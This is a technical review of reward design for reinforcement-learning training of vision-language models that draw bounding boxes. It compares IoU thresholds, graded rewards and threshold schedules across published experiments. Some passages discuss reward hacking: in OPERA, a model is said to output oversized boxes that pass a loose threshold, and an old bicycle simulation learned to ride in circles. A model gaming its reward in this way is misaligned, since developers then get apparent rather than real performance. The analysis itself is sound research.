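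Some schedules end at an IoU threshold of 0.99, which small objects can meet only if the predicted box matches the annotation exactly. Suppose a box is w pixels wide and the model places one vertical edge a single pixel off. If the predicted box is too narrow, the IoU is (w − 1)/w, which reaches 0.99 only when w is at least 100. If it is too wide, the IoU is w/(w + 1), which reaches 0.99 only when w is at least 99. The same holds for height, so a box smaller than 99 pixels in both directions has to match all four coordinates exactly.

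A model that writes whole-number coordinates from 0 to 1000 may be unable to meet a strict threshold. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, one step on this scale is 1.92 pixels, so rounding can move each vertical edge by almost a pixel. If the scoring program compares the result with an annotation in pixels, a box up to about 190 pixels wide can fail an intersection-over-union (IoU) threshold of 0.99 even when the model writes the closest coordinates available.

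Human annotators don't agree closely enough to meet an IoU threshold of 0.99. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a test in which annotators redrew 50,000 boxes without seeing the originals. The mean IoU between the two versions was 0.87, and an earlier study had found 0.88 on PASCAL VOC. Shifting a box sideways by 7% of its width gives an IoU of 0.87, while a threshold of 0.99 allows a shift of only 0.5%.

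How closely annotators agree depends on what they are marking. Elements of a computer interface have sharp edges, yet annotators of medical software in *MedSPOT* (2026) reached a mean IoU of only 0.874, with more than 98% of frames above 0.75. When three people relabelled desktop screenshots for *TargetFinder* (2026), the average IoU for most images was between 0.85 and 0.96, counting only boxes that overlapped by at least 0.5.

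Blurred or flexible objects are much harder to box consistently. For *ChildGaze* (2026), two annotators drew boxes around faces and hands in videos of children. Their boxes had a mean IoU of about 0.89 on faces, but only 0.66 on the children's left hands and 0.69 on their right hands. Over all matched boxes, 14.9% had an IoU below 0.5. If one annotator's boxes served as the answers, a model that matched the other annotator perfectly would fail a pass/fail test at 0.5 on about one box in seven.

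*Label Convergence* (2024) uses such disagreement to estimate a ceiling on mAP, by scoring different people's annotations against each other. A trained model may exceed this ceiling if it learns the habits of a dataset, such as a fixed margin around each object, because it can then agree with the annotations more closely than a second person would. But where annotators vary randomly from box to box, a strict threshold rewards the sampled box that happens to share the annotator's error. People may also find a much looser fit acceptable. *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (2022) cites experiments in which crowd workers approved boxes with an IoU below 0.5.

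Thresholds in pixels also ignore object size, though a ten-pixel error matters more on a button than on a car. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a model to find parts of objects, sets the tolerance for box coordinates to 10% of the correct box's diagonal, with a minimum of 3 pixels and a maximum of 10. A part with a diagonal of 50 pixels gets a tolerance of 5 pixels, half of what VisionReasoner's fixed rule allows. The rule is stricter for small parts and stays the same throughout training.

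### Three thresholds in OPERA

*OPERA* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model with three different fixed thresholds and got very different results. The system finds and outlines an object in a video from a query that can combine text or speech with a sound or a picture. One stage turns sounds and pictures into words, another selects a frame, and a third outputs boxes for that frame. SAM2, a separate model, then turns each box into an outline and follows the object through the video.

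GRPO trains only the box-writing stage. The reward is 0.8 times the F1 score at threshold τ plus 0.2 times a format score. Half of the format score is for a complete reasoning section and half is for a readable list of boxes. Each run lasted 4,000 steps with groups of eight responses. The test used 6,791 samples from the OmniAVS benchmark and a segmentation score that averages how well the predicted region and its contour match the correct ones.

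| Threshold | Segmentation score | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26.7 | Levels off near 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 53.3 | Rises from 0.48 to 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 21.0 | Stays near 0.20 for the first 1,500 steps |

Ni and colleagues attribute the failure at a threshold of 0.7 to sparse reward and the failure at 0.3 to reward hacking, in which the model outputs oversized boxes that pass the loose test. The numbers only partly support this explanation.

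With a threshold of 0.7, the reward curve does look like the result of sparse rewards. Perfect format alone earns 0.20, so a reward stuck at that level suggests that the model formatted its answers correctly but almost never passed the threshold. The final score is harder to explain this way, because a model that gets no signal should stay roughly where it started. The untrained model scored 37.9 even without the stages that interpret sounds and pictures and select a frame, but the model trained at 0.7 scored 21.0 with the whole pipeline, so training must have made it worse.

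The format term may be one cause. With the location reward at zero, differences in format would determine all the advantages, and every update would reinforce arbitrary boxes. The damage could also spread, because the trained model also writes the hints about sounds and pictures and chooses the final frame. The published results don't separate these possibilities, but they do show that the loss was out of proportion to what training normally contributes. At τ = 0.5, with the other two stages switched off, GRPO raised the score by only 4.2 points, from 37.9 to 42.1.

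The explanation for τ = 0.3 doesn't account for the model's lower reward. Every box that passes at 0.5 also passes at 0.3, so the model trained at 0.5, which reached a reward of 0.80, would score at least that much under the looser rule. The model trained at 0.3 reached only about 0.75 under that rule, so it didn't give up accuracy for a higher reward. A loose threshold can explain why boxes stop getting tighter, but not why fewer of them pass an easier test. Oversized boxes may still be part of the explanation, since SAM2 could outline the wrong thing inside them, but the comparison includes no measurements of box size.

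A second experiment varied the weight α on the location reward, with τ fixed at 0.5.

| Weight on location | Weight on format | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 50.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 53.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 25.0 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that with a heavier format term the model can satisfy the reward with badly placed boxes. But if all eight answers in a group have perfect format, the weight cancels out of the advantages, so α = 0.4 gives the same updates as α = 0.8. The weight matters only while format varies within groups. Even then, for a query with one object, α = 0.4 gives 0.7 to a correct box without the required reasoning and 0.6 to a wrong box in perfect format, so the correct box still scores higher. This change alone seems unlikely to explain a 28-point drop. The good result with no format term is easier to explain, because an unreadable box earns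 no location reward either.

Changing either the threshold or the format weight led to drops in score that the reward formulas don't explain, and the tables give one score per setting, with no repeated runs. The simplest reading is that this recipe was unstable and happened to work at τ = 0.5 and α = 0.8. These results are a reason to test the threshold before a long run, but they are weak evidence that sparsity and ambiguity caused the collapses.

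The choice of cutoff doesn't always matter this much. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) compared IoU cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.5 in a secondary reward for consistency between the model's reasoning and its box. After 400 steps, accuracy was 67.6 and 67.4 on one test set and 62.4 and 62.2 on the other. The main reward was the same in both runs, so this is weak evidence about cases where the thresholded reward is the only signal about location.

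### Remedies that leave the threshold alone

Several methods keep the threshold fixed but reduce the number of groups that provide no training signal because all their samples get the same reward. These methods help when rewards are sparse or questions have become too easy, but they don't help the reward distinguish between boxes that pass.

Dynamic sampling, from *DAPO*, discards every question on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and draws new questions until the batch is full. The discarded questions would have added nothing to the update, so dropping them does not change its direction. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) proves a version of this, in which filtering after sampling only rescales the training objective. The benefit comes from the replacement questions. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised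 the score from 42 to 50.

Dynamic sampling requires generating more answers. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) considers a variant that keeps sampling one question until it has both a success and a failure, and calculates that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers on average, where p is the pass rate. That is 3 answers at a pass rate of 50%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. The extra sampling also doesn't guarantee better accuracy. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a run with dynamic sampling and groups of eight reached its best accuracy around step 75, after which the run without it did better.

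The model also learns nothing from the questions that dynamic sampling discards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that hard questions are the most likely to be discarded, which leaves the model training on questions of medium difficulty. If small objects rarely pass a strict threshold, the filter will mostly remove questions about small objects. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that, on hard questions, filtering increases the average size of the advantage more for wrong answers than for right ones, because it removes the groups in which every answer is wrong and has an advantage of zero. The paper concludes that the model learns mainly to avoid observed mistakes. Within each remaining group, however, the positive and negative advantages still add up to zero.

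For boxes, a filter that removes groups with identical rewards has to use the location reward alone. If every readable box in a group misses and two answers are unreadable, the total rewards still vary because the unreadable answers lose the format reward, so a filter based on the total would keep the group.

Larger groups are more likely to give a signal on hard questions. At a pass rate of 5%, going from 8 answers to 64 raises the share of groups with a signal from 34% to 96%. Bay and Yearick calculate that for the average update to reach 95% of the size it would have in a very large group, a group needs 11 answers when the pass rate is 50% and 69 when it is 5%. But larger groups don't produce passing boxes at a higher rate. At a pass rate of 5%, 64 samples contain about three passing boxes whether they all come from one question or are spread over eight. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore gives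 extra samples only to the harder questions.

Another option is to change the advantage. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) drops the comparison with the group and gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, so a group of eight failures still updates the model. On average, the update from such groups raises the chance that at least one of the G samples succeeds. This signal is crude for boxes, because a box with an IoU of 0.48 gets the same −1 as one in the wrong corner, and nothing in the group shows the model where the object is.

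Developers can also remove unsuitable questions before training. The V-Triune team had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each detection and grounding question 16 times, with an IoU threshold of 0.5, and kept questions whose summed IoU reward was between 2 and 10. If failed boxes count as zero, the lower limit requires at least two passes, and two are enough only if both boxes are perfect. The upper limit removes questions that the model already answers with close-fitting boxes. Some questions that the model always passes can remain, since sixteen boxes with IoUs between 0.5 and 0.7 and an average of 0.6 add up to 9.6. Such a question would give no training signal under a pass/fail reward at 0.5, but it would give one if the threshold later rose to 0.6, which only some of the boxes reach.

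Filtering helped a little in *One RL to See Them All*, which compares the filtered data with a random selection of the same size from the same sources. On COCO images with several objects, mAP was 41.41 with filtering and 40.38 without. Results improved on nine of ten benchmarks, mostly by less than three points, and fell by 1.57 points on VStar, a test of visual search. The comparison tests all of V-Triune's filters together, including rules on box size and filters for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, so the difficulty filter for boxes may account for only part of the difference.

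A filter based on the starting model also goes out of date. In *UniVG-R1*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the average IoU of each question's sampled boxes during GRPO training. The share of questions with an average above 0.7 grew steadily, while the shares of medium and hard questions shrank. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, a question with an average of 0.8 can produce as large an update as one with an average of 0.2. They therefore multiplied each question's update by a weight that falls as its average IoU rises. They tried several weighting functions, and all improved the results. The weights adapt to the model throughout training, but they can't produce an update from a group whose advantages are all zero. The method worked here because the location reward was the raw IoU, which rarely gives eight different boxes the same score.

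## Whether a graded reward makes thresholds unnecessary

Rewarding each box with its raw IoU avoids both problems of a fixed threshold. A near miss gets almost as much reward as a box that would just pass the threshold, so the model can learn from a group in which no box is good yet. The boxes in a group also rarely all get the same reward, because two different boxes seldom have exactly the same IoU. Raw IoU also removes the risk of choosing a bad threshold. In OPERA, segmentation scores differed by 32.3 points between the best and worst of three thresholds, and Ni and colleagues call the threshold the most sensitive setting in their GRPO training.

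Raw IoU also removes the extra reward for hedging. In the earlier example with two equally likely places, a pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 favoured the box covering both. With raw IoU, the average advantage is 0 for all three kinds of box. Once the model assigns a higher probability to one place, a box around that place gets a higher reward on average.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) argues that IoU is hard to game because a model can't raise its overlap with the correct box without locating the object better. In Verma's training run on RefCOCO, the IoU rose from 0.321 to a peak of 0.881 at step 44, then fell to 0.790 by step 84. A model can therefore learn from raw IoU, but Verma does not explain the fall or compare the run with one that used a pass/fail reward.

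A graded reward may still need tuning when an image has several objects, because the program has to determine which pairs of boxes count as matches. *EviRover* gives graded credit but keeps a matching threshold and adds an exponent, so its reward has two settings, one more than a pass/fail reward.

### Small differences between boxes

Late in training, the boxes in a group may differ by only 0.01 in IoU, while a pass/fail reward always separates passing from failing boxes by 1. This seems to make raw IoU a weak signal. But suppose every reward r in a group becomes ar + b, where a is positive. The group mean becomes a · mean + b and the standard deviation becomes a · std, so the new advantage is

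(ar + b − a · mean − b) / (a · std) = (r − mean) / std

which is the old advantage. *Scene-R1* (2025), a recipe for finding objects in 3D scenes, also notes that this standardization makes the update independent of the reward's scale. This is why, in the earlier example, four boxes with IoUs from 0.80 to 0.83 had the same advantages as four from 0.2 to 0.8.

Small differences in IoU have little effect on training when another part of the reward varies much more. Suppose seven boxes have IoUs from 0.80 to 0.86 in steps of 0.01, and an eighth answer is unreadable and earns nothing. If the reward is the IoU plus 1 for correct format, the seven readable answers get advantages between 0.33 and 0.43, so training reinforces the worst box almost as strongly as the best. Without the unreadable answer, their advantages would run from −1.5 to 1.5. Replacing the IoU with a pass/fail score at 0.83 would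 keep an advantage gap of 1.44 between passing and failing boxes even with the unreadable answer in the group, but only because 0.83 happens to split these boxes. At a threshold of 0.5, all seven would pass and get the same reward.

Thresholds also matter if the recipe doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick explain that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and uses r − mean as the advantage. The group with IoUs from 0.80 to 0.83 then has advantages of at most 0.015, compared with 0.3 for the group with IoUs from 0.2 to 0.8. A pass/fail threshold that splits either group in half gives advantages of ±0.5.

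Some recent recipes drop the division. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing it raised the score for how well a model's stated confidence matched its actual confidence by 0.06 on average. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally hurt final performance on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Neither result comes from training on boxes. For boxes, dropping the division makes the update from each group proportional to the differences in IoU, which is reasonable if the goal is a high mean IoU. A developer who wants to keep improving boxes that are already good has more reason to use the division or a strict threshold.

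The division can also amplify noise. If two sampled boxes differ by only 0.01 in IoU, far less than annotators typically disagree, the higher score may only reflect where the annotator drew an edge. *Hi-Token* reports that moving every coordinate of a correct box by three steps on a scale of 1000 lowers the IoU by 6.1% for objects that cover less than 5% of the image, and by 2.8% for those that cover more than 10%. GRPO turns differences of this size into advantages as large as those from much bigger differences. If the annotation errors are random, they mostly cancel over many images, so they slow learning more than they misdirect it.

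With a loose threshold, this noise doesn't affect the reward, because all boxes that pass get the same reward. Capping a graded reward, as the two-cutoff map does, has a similar effect. So does increasing the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.01, the advantages in the group from 0.80 to 0.83 shrink by 47%, while those in the group from 0.2 to 0.8 shrink by only 4%.

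### Boxes that miss the object

Raw IoU is 0 for every box that doesn't overlap the object, so a group in which all boxes miss gives the model no information about location. A threshold makes this worse, since it also gives 0 to boxes that overlap the object too little. The objection is therefore a reason to replace raw IoU with a different graded reward, but not a reason to use a threshold.

Generalized IoU is one such reward. Let C be the smallest upright rectangle that contains both boxes. Then

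generalized IoU = IoU − (area of C outside both boxes) / (area of C)

For boxes that don't overlap, the value is negative and falls towards −1 as they move apart. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes it as a training loss that guides separate boxes towards each other. *Distance-IoU Loss* (2019) proposes another score, which uses the distance d between the centres of the two boxes and the diagonal c of the rectangle C:

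distance IoU = IoU − d² / c²

Suppose the correct box runs from 0 to 100 pixels horizontally, and all boxes are 100 pixels tall and at the same vertical position in the image.

| Predicted box | IoU | Generalized IoU | Distance IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 600 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.68 |
| 200 to 300 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| 200 to 300, moved 50 pixels closer | 0 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| 200 to 300, stretched 50 pixels towards the object | 0 | −0.17 | −0.31 |

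Generalized IoU and distance IoU are both higher for closer boxes. Generalized IoU rewards stretching a box more than moving it, while distance IoU rewards the two changes almost equally. *Improving Generalization Performance of YOLOv8 for Camera Trap Object Detection* (2024) describes the extra reward for stretching as a drawback of the generalized IoU loss, which expands a box that misses until it overlaps the object. A detector trained with these losses follows their gradient directly, but GRPO can only reinforce boxes that the model samples. The extra reward for stretching therefore matters in GRPO only if the sampled boxes differ in size.

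If scores can be negative, an unreadable answer that earns 0 gets a higher location reward than a readable box that misses and earns −0.4. Using (generalized IoU + 1)/2 for readable boxes fixes this, because they then earn at least 0. By the rescaling argument, this does not change the advantages in a group where all the boxes are readable.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artemis*, use generalized IoU in the reward for the final answer. Their model also lists other objects as part of its reasoning, and those boxes earn credit only at an IoU of 0.8 or more. They say they set this threshold because the model tends to list many candidate boxes, and poor ones can destabilize training.

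Distance is a useful signal when the model has found the right object but misplaced the box, and less useful when it has picked the wrong object. If the phrase describes one of five dogs, a box around a neighboring dog earns more than a box around a dog across the picture, though the model has picked the wrong dog in both cases.

### Large and small objects

Another objection is that large regions dominate training. In *Ground-R1*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose a region of an image, look at an enlarged crop of it and answer a question. For each question, the model sampled four regions and two answers per region. Large regions consistently earned higher rewards during training than small ones. Cao and colleagues argue that small regions therefore got negative advantages, which taught the model to prefer large, prominent regions even when the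 answer depended on a small detail.

They replaced GRPO with a method that sorts the sampled regions into three size classes. One part of the advantage compares answers only within the same class, and the other part rewards answers from the class with the highest average reward. The table gives the results on V*, a visual search test, and on HR-Bench, which uses very large images.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
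|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 85.3 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Comparison within size classes only | 81.7 | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| Comparison between size classes only | 81.2 | 72.6 | 68.8 |
| Both | 87.4 | 75.0 | 71.1 |

The full method gained 1.2 to 2.1 points over standard GRPO, but comparing answers within each size class, without the rest of the method, did worse than standard GRPO on all three tests. This suggests that small regions having to compete with large ones isn't the only problem.

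The argument also doesn't apply directly to IoU rewards. *Ground-R1* rewards a correct answer in the right format, and the model is free to choose any region, so regions of different sizes compete within one group. In ordinary grounding, every box in a group targets the same object. If boxes around buttons average an IoU of 0.3 and boxes around cars average 0.8, GRPO subtracts 0.3 from the buttons' scores and 0.8 from the cars', so the cars' higher scores do not give the buttons negative advantages.

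Raw IoU can still put small objects at a disadvantage, because small position errors are enough to make every box in a group miss. A threshold adds to this disadvantage, because the same error in pixels can leave a large box above the threshold and a small one below it. Raw IoU would give the small box some credit.

### Experiments with graded and thresholded rewards

The most direct test comes from *Seg-Zero* (2025), which trains a model to locate an object so that a separate program can outline it. The paper compares its pass/fail accuracy rewards with soft versions, using GRPO on 9,000 examples. On RefCOCOg, the pass/fail rewards scored 73.6 and the soft ones 70.2. On ReasonSeg, whose questions need more reasoning, the scores were nearly equal, at 53.8 for pass/fail and 54.1 for soft. The RefCOCOg result favours thresholds, but other settings mattered at least as much. For example, reducing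 the group size from eight to four lowered the RefCOCOg score from 73.6 to 66.8.

Hi-GAR, the reward in *Hi-Token*, adds both thresholds and coordinate checks to raw IoU. For a readable box with IoU x, the reward is

R = 0.5 + x + g · (0.5H + 2B)

The 0.5 is for correct format. H measures each coordinate against tolerances of 50, 10 and 3 steps on a scale of 1000, and reaches 1 when all four coordinates meet all three tolerances. B adds 0.5 at an IoU of 0.5, another 1 at 0.9 and another 2 at 0.95. The gate g is 1 if x is above 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so boxes that miss get nothing for having some coordinates nearly right. A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 80,000 RefCOCO examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO.

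| Training | Mean IoU | Acc@0.5 | Acc@0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.4 | 79.0 | 31.7 |
| Then GRPO with IoU only | 76.1 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| Then GRPO with Hi-GAR, no gate | 80.4 | 91.9 | 31.3 |
| Then GRPO with full Hi-GAR | 84.3 | 93.1 | 33.4 |

Raw IoU raised Acc@0.5 by 10 points but lowered Acc@0.95 by 1.4. The full Hi-GAR reward did better on all three measures. Thresholds account for most of Hi-GAR, even though it looks like a refined graded reward. A perfect box earns 9, of which 7 come from threshold bonuses, including 4 for crossing 0.95. The result therefore supports adding thresholds to raw IoU, but it doesn't show how much they contribute, because no run leaves out only the bonuses or only the coordinate checks.

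The gate raised the mean IoU by 3.9 points, a surprisingly large effect for removing a coordinate credit of at most 0.5. It removes that credit only from boxes that miss the object or barely touch it, whose IoU is too low to earn a bonus anyway. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the effect. If every box in a group misses, the coordinate credit can be the only thing that differs, and the division turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Training then reinforces boxes that share an edge position with the object without covering it. Generalized and distance IoU may have the same problem because they also give such groups a signal, though they measure closeness differently.

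The drop at 0.95 under raw IoU seems to conflict with *Perception-R1*, in which Yu and colleagues reported a gain of 2.0 points at that threshold. But *Hi-Token* reports that the released code for *Perception-R1* squares the IoU. Squaring favours strict thresholds because, in the mixture described earlier, it puts a weight of 2t on each threshold t. Three quarters of the total weight then lies above 0.5, compared with half for raw IoU. If the published model used the squared reward, its gains are not evidence for weighting thresholds evenly.

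Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation* that a binary reward beat two continuous ones, but the reward scored a caption, not a box. Their model, DPAD, also writes a caption for the object it has located. CLIP, a model that measures how well text fits an image, compares the caption with a crop of the correct object (similarity S₁) and with the whole picture (similarity S₂). The binary reward is 1 if S₁ is larger than S₂ and 0 otherwise.

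| Caption reward | ReasonSeg test | RefCOCOg test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 71.3 |
| S₁ − S₂ | 57.6 | 70.8 |
| S₁ · max(0, S₁ − S₂) | 58.4 | 71.6 |
| Binary | 60.8 | 72.6 |

Yang and colleagues blame numerical noise and changes of scale in the continuous rewards, but the size of those rewards could also explain the result. On ReasonSeg, the finished model's captions average about 0.255 for S₁ and 0.226 for S₂, so the first continuous reward is typically around 0.03 and the second below 0.01. The recipe adds them to format and location rewards that jump by 1, including a pass/fail box reward at an IoU of 0.5. Whenever one of those varies within a group, it far outweighs the continuous caption reward, whereas the binary caption reward is large enough to matter. Scaling up the continuous rewards until they varied about as much as the binary one would have made the comparison fairer.

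An experiment by Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) seems to favour plain IoU, but it has a similar limitation, because they describe no run with a pass/fail reward. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to draw a box, look at it on the image and correct it twice. Their first reward had six parts and 15 adjustable parameters, including terms for improvement and efficiency. Training was unstable, and the parts partly cancelled each other out. Training became stable when they switched to a simpler reward, the IoU of the last box plus 0.1 times the share of readable boxes. This is a reason to keep rewards simple, but a pass/fail reward would also have been simple.

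In their results, GRPO with an IoU reward on the last box raised that box's Acc@0.5 from 64.0 for the supervised model to 73.9. The first box's accuracy barely changed, from 79.6 to 79.4, so the model still did best when it didn't try to correct itself.

Rewards between these extremes have had some success. *SAM-R1* (2025), which rewards the outline of an object instead of its box, found that a reward with several tiers beat the best single threshold by 0.8 points on RefCOCOg. *VideoSEG-O3* (2026) says it maps IoU to tiers to stabilize training, but its main reward is partly graded. For outlines in a video, the reward is −1 up to an IoU of 0.2, is 0 from 0.2 to 0.4, and then rises steadily until the IoU reaches 0.9.

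A graded reward can also fail. *Semantic segmentation with reward* (2025) used the mean IoU of a whole image as the reward to train a network that assigns a category to each pixel, and training hardly converged. A 512 × 512 image has 262,144 pixels to classify, and one overall score gives very little information about which were classified correctly. A single box has only four coordinates, so its IoU gives much more information about each one.

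### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison of raw IoU with a threshold needs the same training data and starting model in both runs. *Hi-Token* shows how much the starting model can matter. After GRPO, a model that began with 30,000 supervised examples had almost the same Acc@0.5 as one that began with 80,000 (93.0 and 93.1), but its Acc@0.95 was only 6.5, compared with 33.4. Nearly all of that gap in Acc@0.95 existed before reinforcement learning, when the two models scored 5.4 and 31.7. The gap is also far larger than the 3.1 points that separated Hi-GAR from raw IoU.

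The location reward should also have the same influence relative to the other terms in both versions. Giving both a maximum of 1 isn't enough. In a group with IoUs from 0.80 to 0.86, raw IoU has a standard deviation of about 0.02, while a pass/fail reward that splits the group has one of about 0.5. The same format term will therefore outweigh raw IoU far more easily than the pass/fail reward. One solution is to scale the location rewards so that they typically vary by the same amount within a group. Another is to start from a model that already gets the format right every time, so that the format term has no effect.

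Both runs should use the same number of sampled answers and training steps. The threshold needs tuning on separate validation data, because a badly chosen one could decide the result. Any extra tuning runs count toward the total training the threshold required. Scores should also be reported at several IoU levels, because the raw IoU reward in *Hi-Token* looked very good at 0.5 and slightly harmful at 0.95.

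*VIEScore2* (2026), which trains a model to rate images and mark the regions its rating is based on, comes close to this standard. It compares reward components using the same starting model, data, sampling budget and number of training steps. It also repeats GRPO three times, with gains of 0.024 to 0.029 in the overlap score, and finds that another round of supervised training adds only 0.001. None of the experiments above compares raw IoU with a tuned threshold for boxes under such conditions, though *MedLoc-R1* includes a raw-IoU run as a baseline for a threshold that rises during training.

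## Raising the threshold at set points in training

A loose threshold gives the model boxes that pass, so it has something to learn from, while a strict one rewards only accurate boxes. Some developers try to get both benefits by raising the threshold during training. In a step-based schedule, they choose the thresholds and the switch points in advance, so the threshold rises on schedule regardless of what the model has learned.

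### The argument for starting loose

The argument for going from loose to strict has three premises:

1. Early in training, some boxes have to pass, because a group in which every box fails teaches the model nothing about location.
2. Getting better at a loose threshold also makes the model more likely to pass a stricter one.
3. The final threshold determines which boxes are optimal, so a loose start does no lasting harm.

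The more often a model already passes the strict threshold, the less it needs a looser one early in training. At a pass rate of 20%, most groups of eight samples already give a training signal. Raw IoU also provides early rewards, and it has no switch points to choose.

Progress at a loose threshold often improves accuracy at stricter ones, since a model that finds the right object more often will usually draw more tight boxes around it. But a pass/fail reward at 0.5 gives all passing boxes the same reward, so any improvement at 0.9 is a by-product. In *Hi-Token*, even training on raw IoU improved accuracy at 0.5 but slightly reduced it at 0.95. Improvement at a stricter threshold also requires that the sampled boxes vary enough for some to pass it.

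The premise about the final threshold depends on whether training can reach the new optimum. GRPO reinforces only boxes that the model samples, the last stage has a limited number of steps, and in many recipes a KL term keeps the model near its starting point. Behavior learned under the loose threshold can therefore persist to the end of training.

### When the best box changes with the threshold

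A perfect box has an IoU of 1 and passes every threshold, so if the model can locate the annotated box exactly, predicting that box is optimal in every stage. With a pass/fail reward, many less accurate boxes are also optimal at a loose threshold because they earn the same reward as the perfect box. Raising the threshold rules some of them out.

They can disagree when the model is uncertain. The best box under a pass/fail reward is the one most likely to pass, which depends on the threshold. Suppose a dog's body is 100 pixels wide and its tail adds another 40. The model gives a 60% probability that the annotated box stops at the body and a 40% probability that it includes the tail. All the boxes share left, top and bottom edges, so the model only has to choose a width.

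| Threshold | Best widths, pass/fail | Expected reward | Best width, gated | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 to 200 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 112 to 125 | 1.00 | 112 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 90 to 111 | 0.60 | 100 | 0.60 |

A compromise box 120 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.83 with the short box and 0.86 with the long one, so it always passes a threshold of 0.8 and always fails one of 0.9. A model that has learned this compromise gets no reward on such images once the threshold rises to 0.9, and it recovers only if it samples a narrower or wider box. The intermediate stage has therefore made the final stage harder. With raw IoU as the reward, the 100-pixel box has the higher expected reward throughout training, at 0.89 compared with 0.84 for the compromise.

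The earlier example of a box covering two possible places is a more extreme case of the same conflict. Small uncertainties, like the one about the tail, are probably more common. Since annotators disagree about edges, a model's uncertainty about an edge will often be large enough to matter at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9.

### Ordering examples by difficulty

Papers often describe threshold schedules as curriculum learning, which means training on easy material before hard material. Curriculum learning usually changes the order of the examples and leaves the reward alone. Yan, Chen and Zou (2026), in *Start Small, Think Big*, apply it to grounding with a method called CuRPO. They have a model write about eight chains of reasoning for each training question, then sort the questions by the average length of their chains, shortest first. Longer reasoning tended to earn lower reward in their data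 (correlation −0.44). They also tried sorting by reward. The reward is generalized IoU, rescaled to run from 0 to 2, plus a format term, and it stays fixed throughout training.

The table gives mAP for a 2-billion-parameter model. Visual-RFT is the baseline, and the other three columns are versions of CuRPO.

| Test set | Visual-RFT | Random order | By reasoning length | By reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
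| RefCOCO, validation | 21.28 | 33.09 | 33.80 | 32.64 |
| RefCOCO, test | 20.38 | 29.92 | 31.42 | 27.89 |
| RefCOCO+, validation | 18.41 | 26.82 | 26.18 | 26.85 |
| RefCOCO+, test | 20.90 | 24.34 | 25.10 | 23.55 |
| RefCOCOg, validation | 23.39 | 27.98 | 29.27 | 32.65 |

Most of the improvement appears even with the questions in random order, so it must come from another difference from the baseline, such as the reward. Compared with random order, sorting by length changed the score by between −0.6 and +1.5 points. Sorting by reward clearly helped only on RefCOCOg, where it raised the score by 4.7 points, and it lowered the score on the RefCOCO test set by 2.0 points.

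These results provide little evidence about threshold schedules. Under CuRPO, the best answer to a question is the same whenever the question comes up, whereas a threshold schedule can change it, as in the example of the dog's tail.

With a pass/fail reward, raising the threshold during training can reverse the usual curriculum, so that the model learns from hard questions first and easy ones last. This can happen even though the standard for each question rises. At a threshold of 0.5, a capable model always passes on large, clear objects, so those questions give no signal and it learns from harder ones. At 0.9, it passes only some attempts on the easy questions and fails every attempt on the hard ones, so it learns from the easy ones. A gated reward partly avoids this reversal because it still ranks the passing boxes on easy questions while the threshold is low.

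### Why the reward-shaping guarantee does not apply

Reward shaping, which adds temporary guidance to a reward, can go wrong. In a talk about a well-known theorem on shaping, Klassen (2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

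Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the program moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With γ = 1, a rider who goes in a circle gains potential on one side and loses the same amount on the other. The additions cancel over any path apart from the potentials at its two ends. If the final state has a potential of zero, every path from the same start receives the same total addition, −Φ(start), so the ranking of paths doesn't change. The theorem covers discounted rewards as well.

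When a model writes a box, the starting state is the question, and each token leads to a new state. Potential-based shaping would therefore add the same total to every answer to a question, which GRPO would remove by subtracting the group mean. By contrast, raising a pass/fail threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one point from boxes with IoUs between those values and nothing from the others. Since this change differs between answers to the same question, no potential function can produce it.

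The guarantee therefore doesn't cover threshold schedules. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal behaviour unless the task meets further assumptions. One such assumption is that the annotated box is certain, which makes the perfect box optimal at every threshold. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) mention a later extension to potentials that vary during learning, but it doesn't cover threshold schedules either, because the added rewards must still be differences in potential, which cancel along a trajectory.

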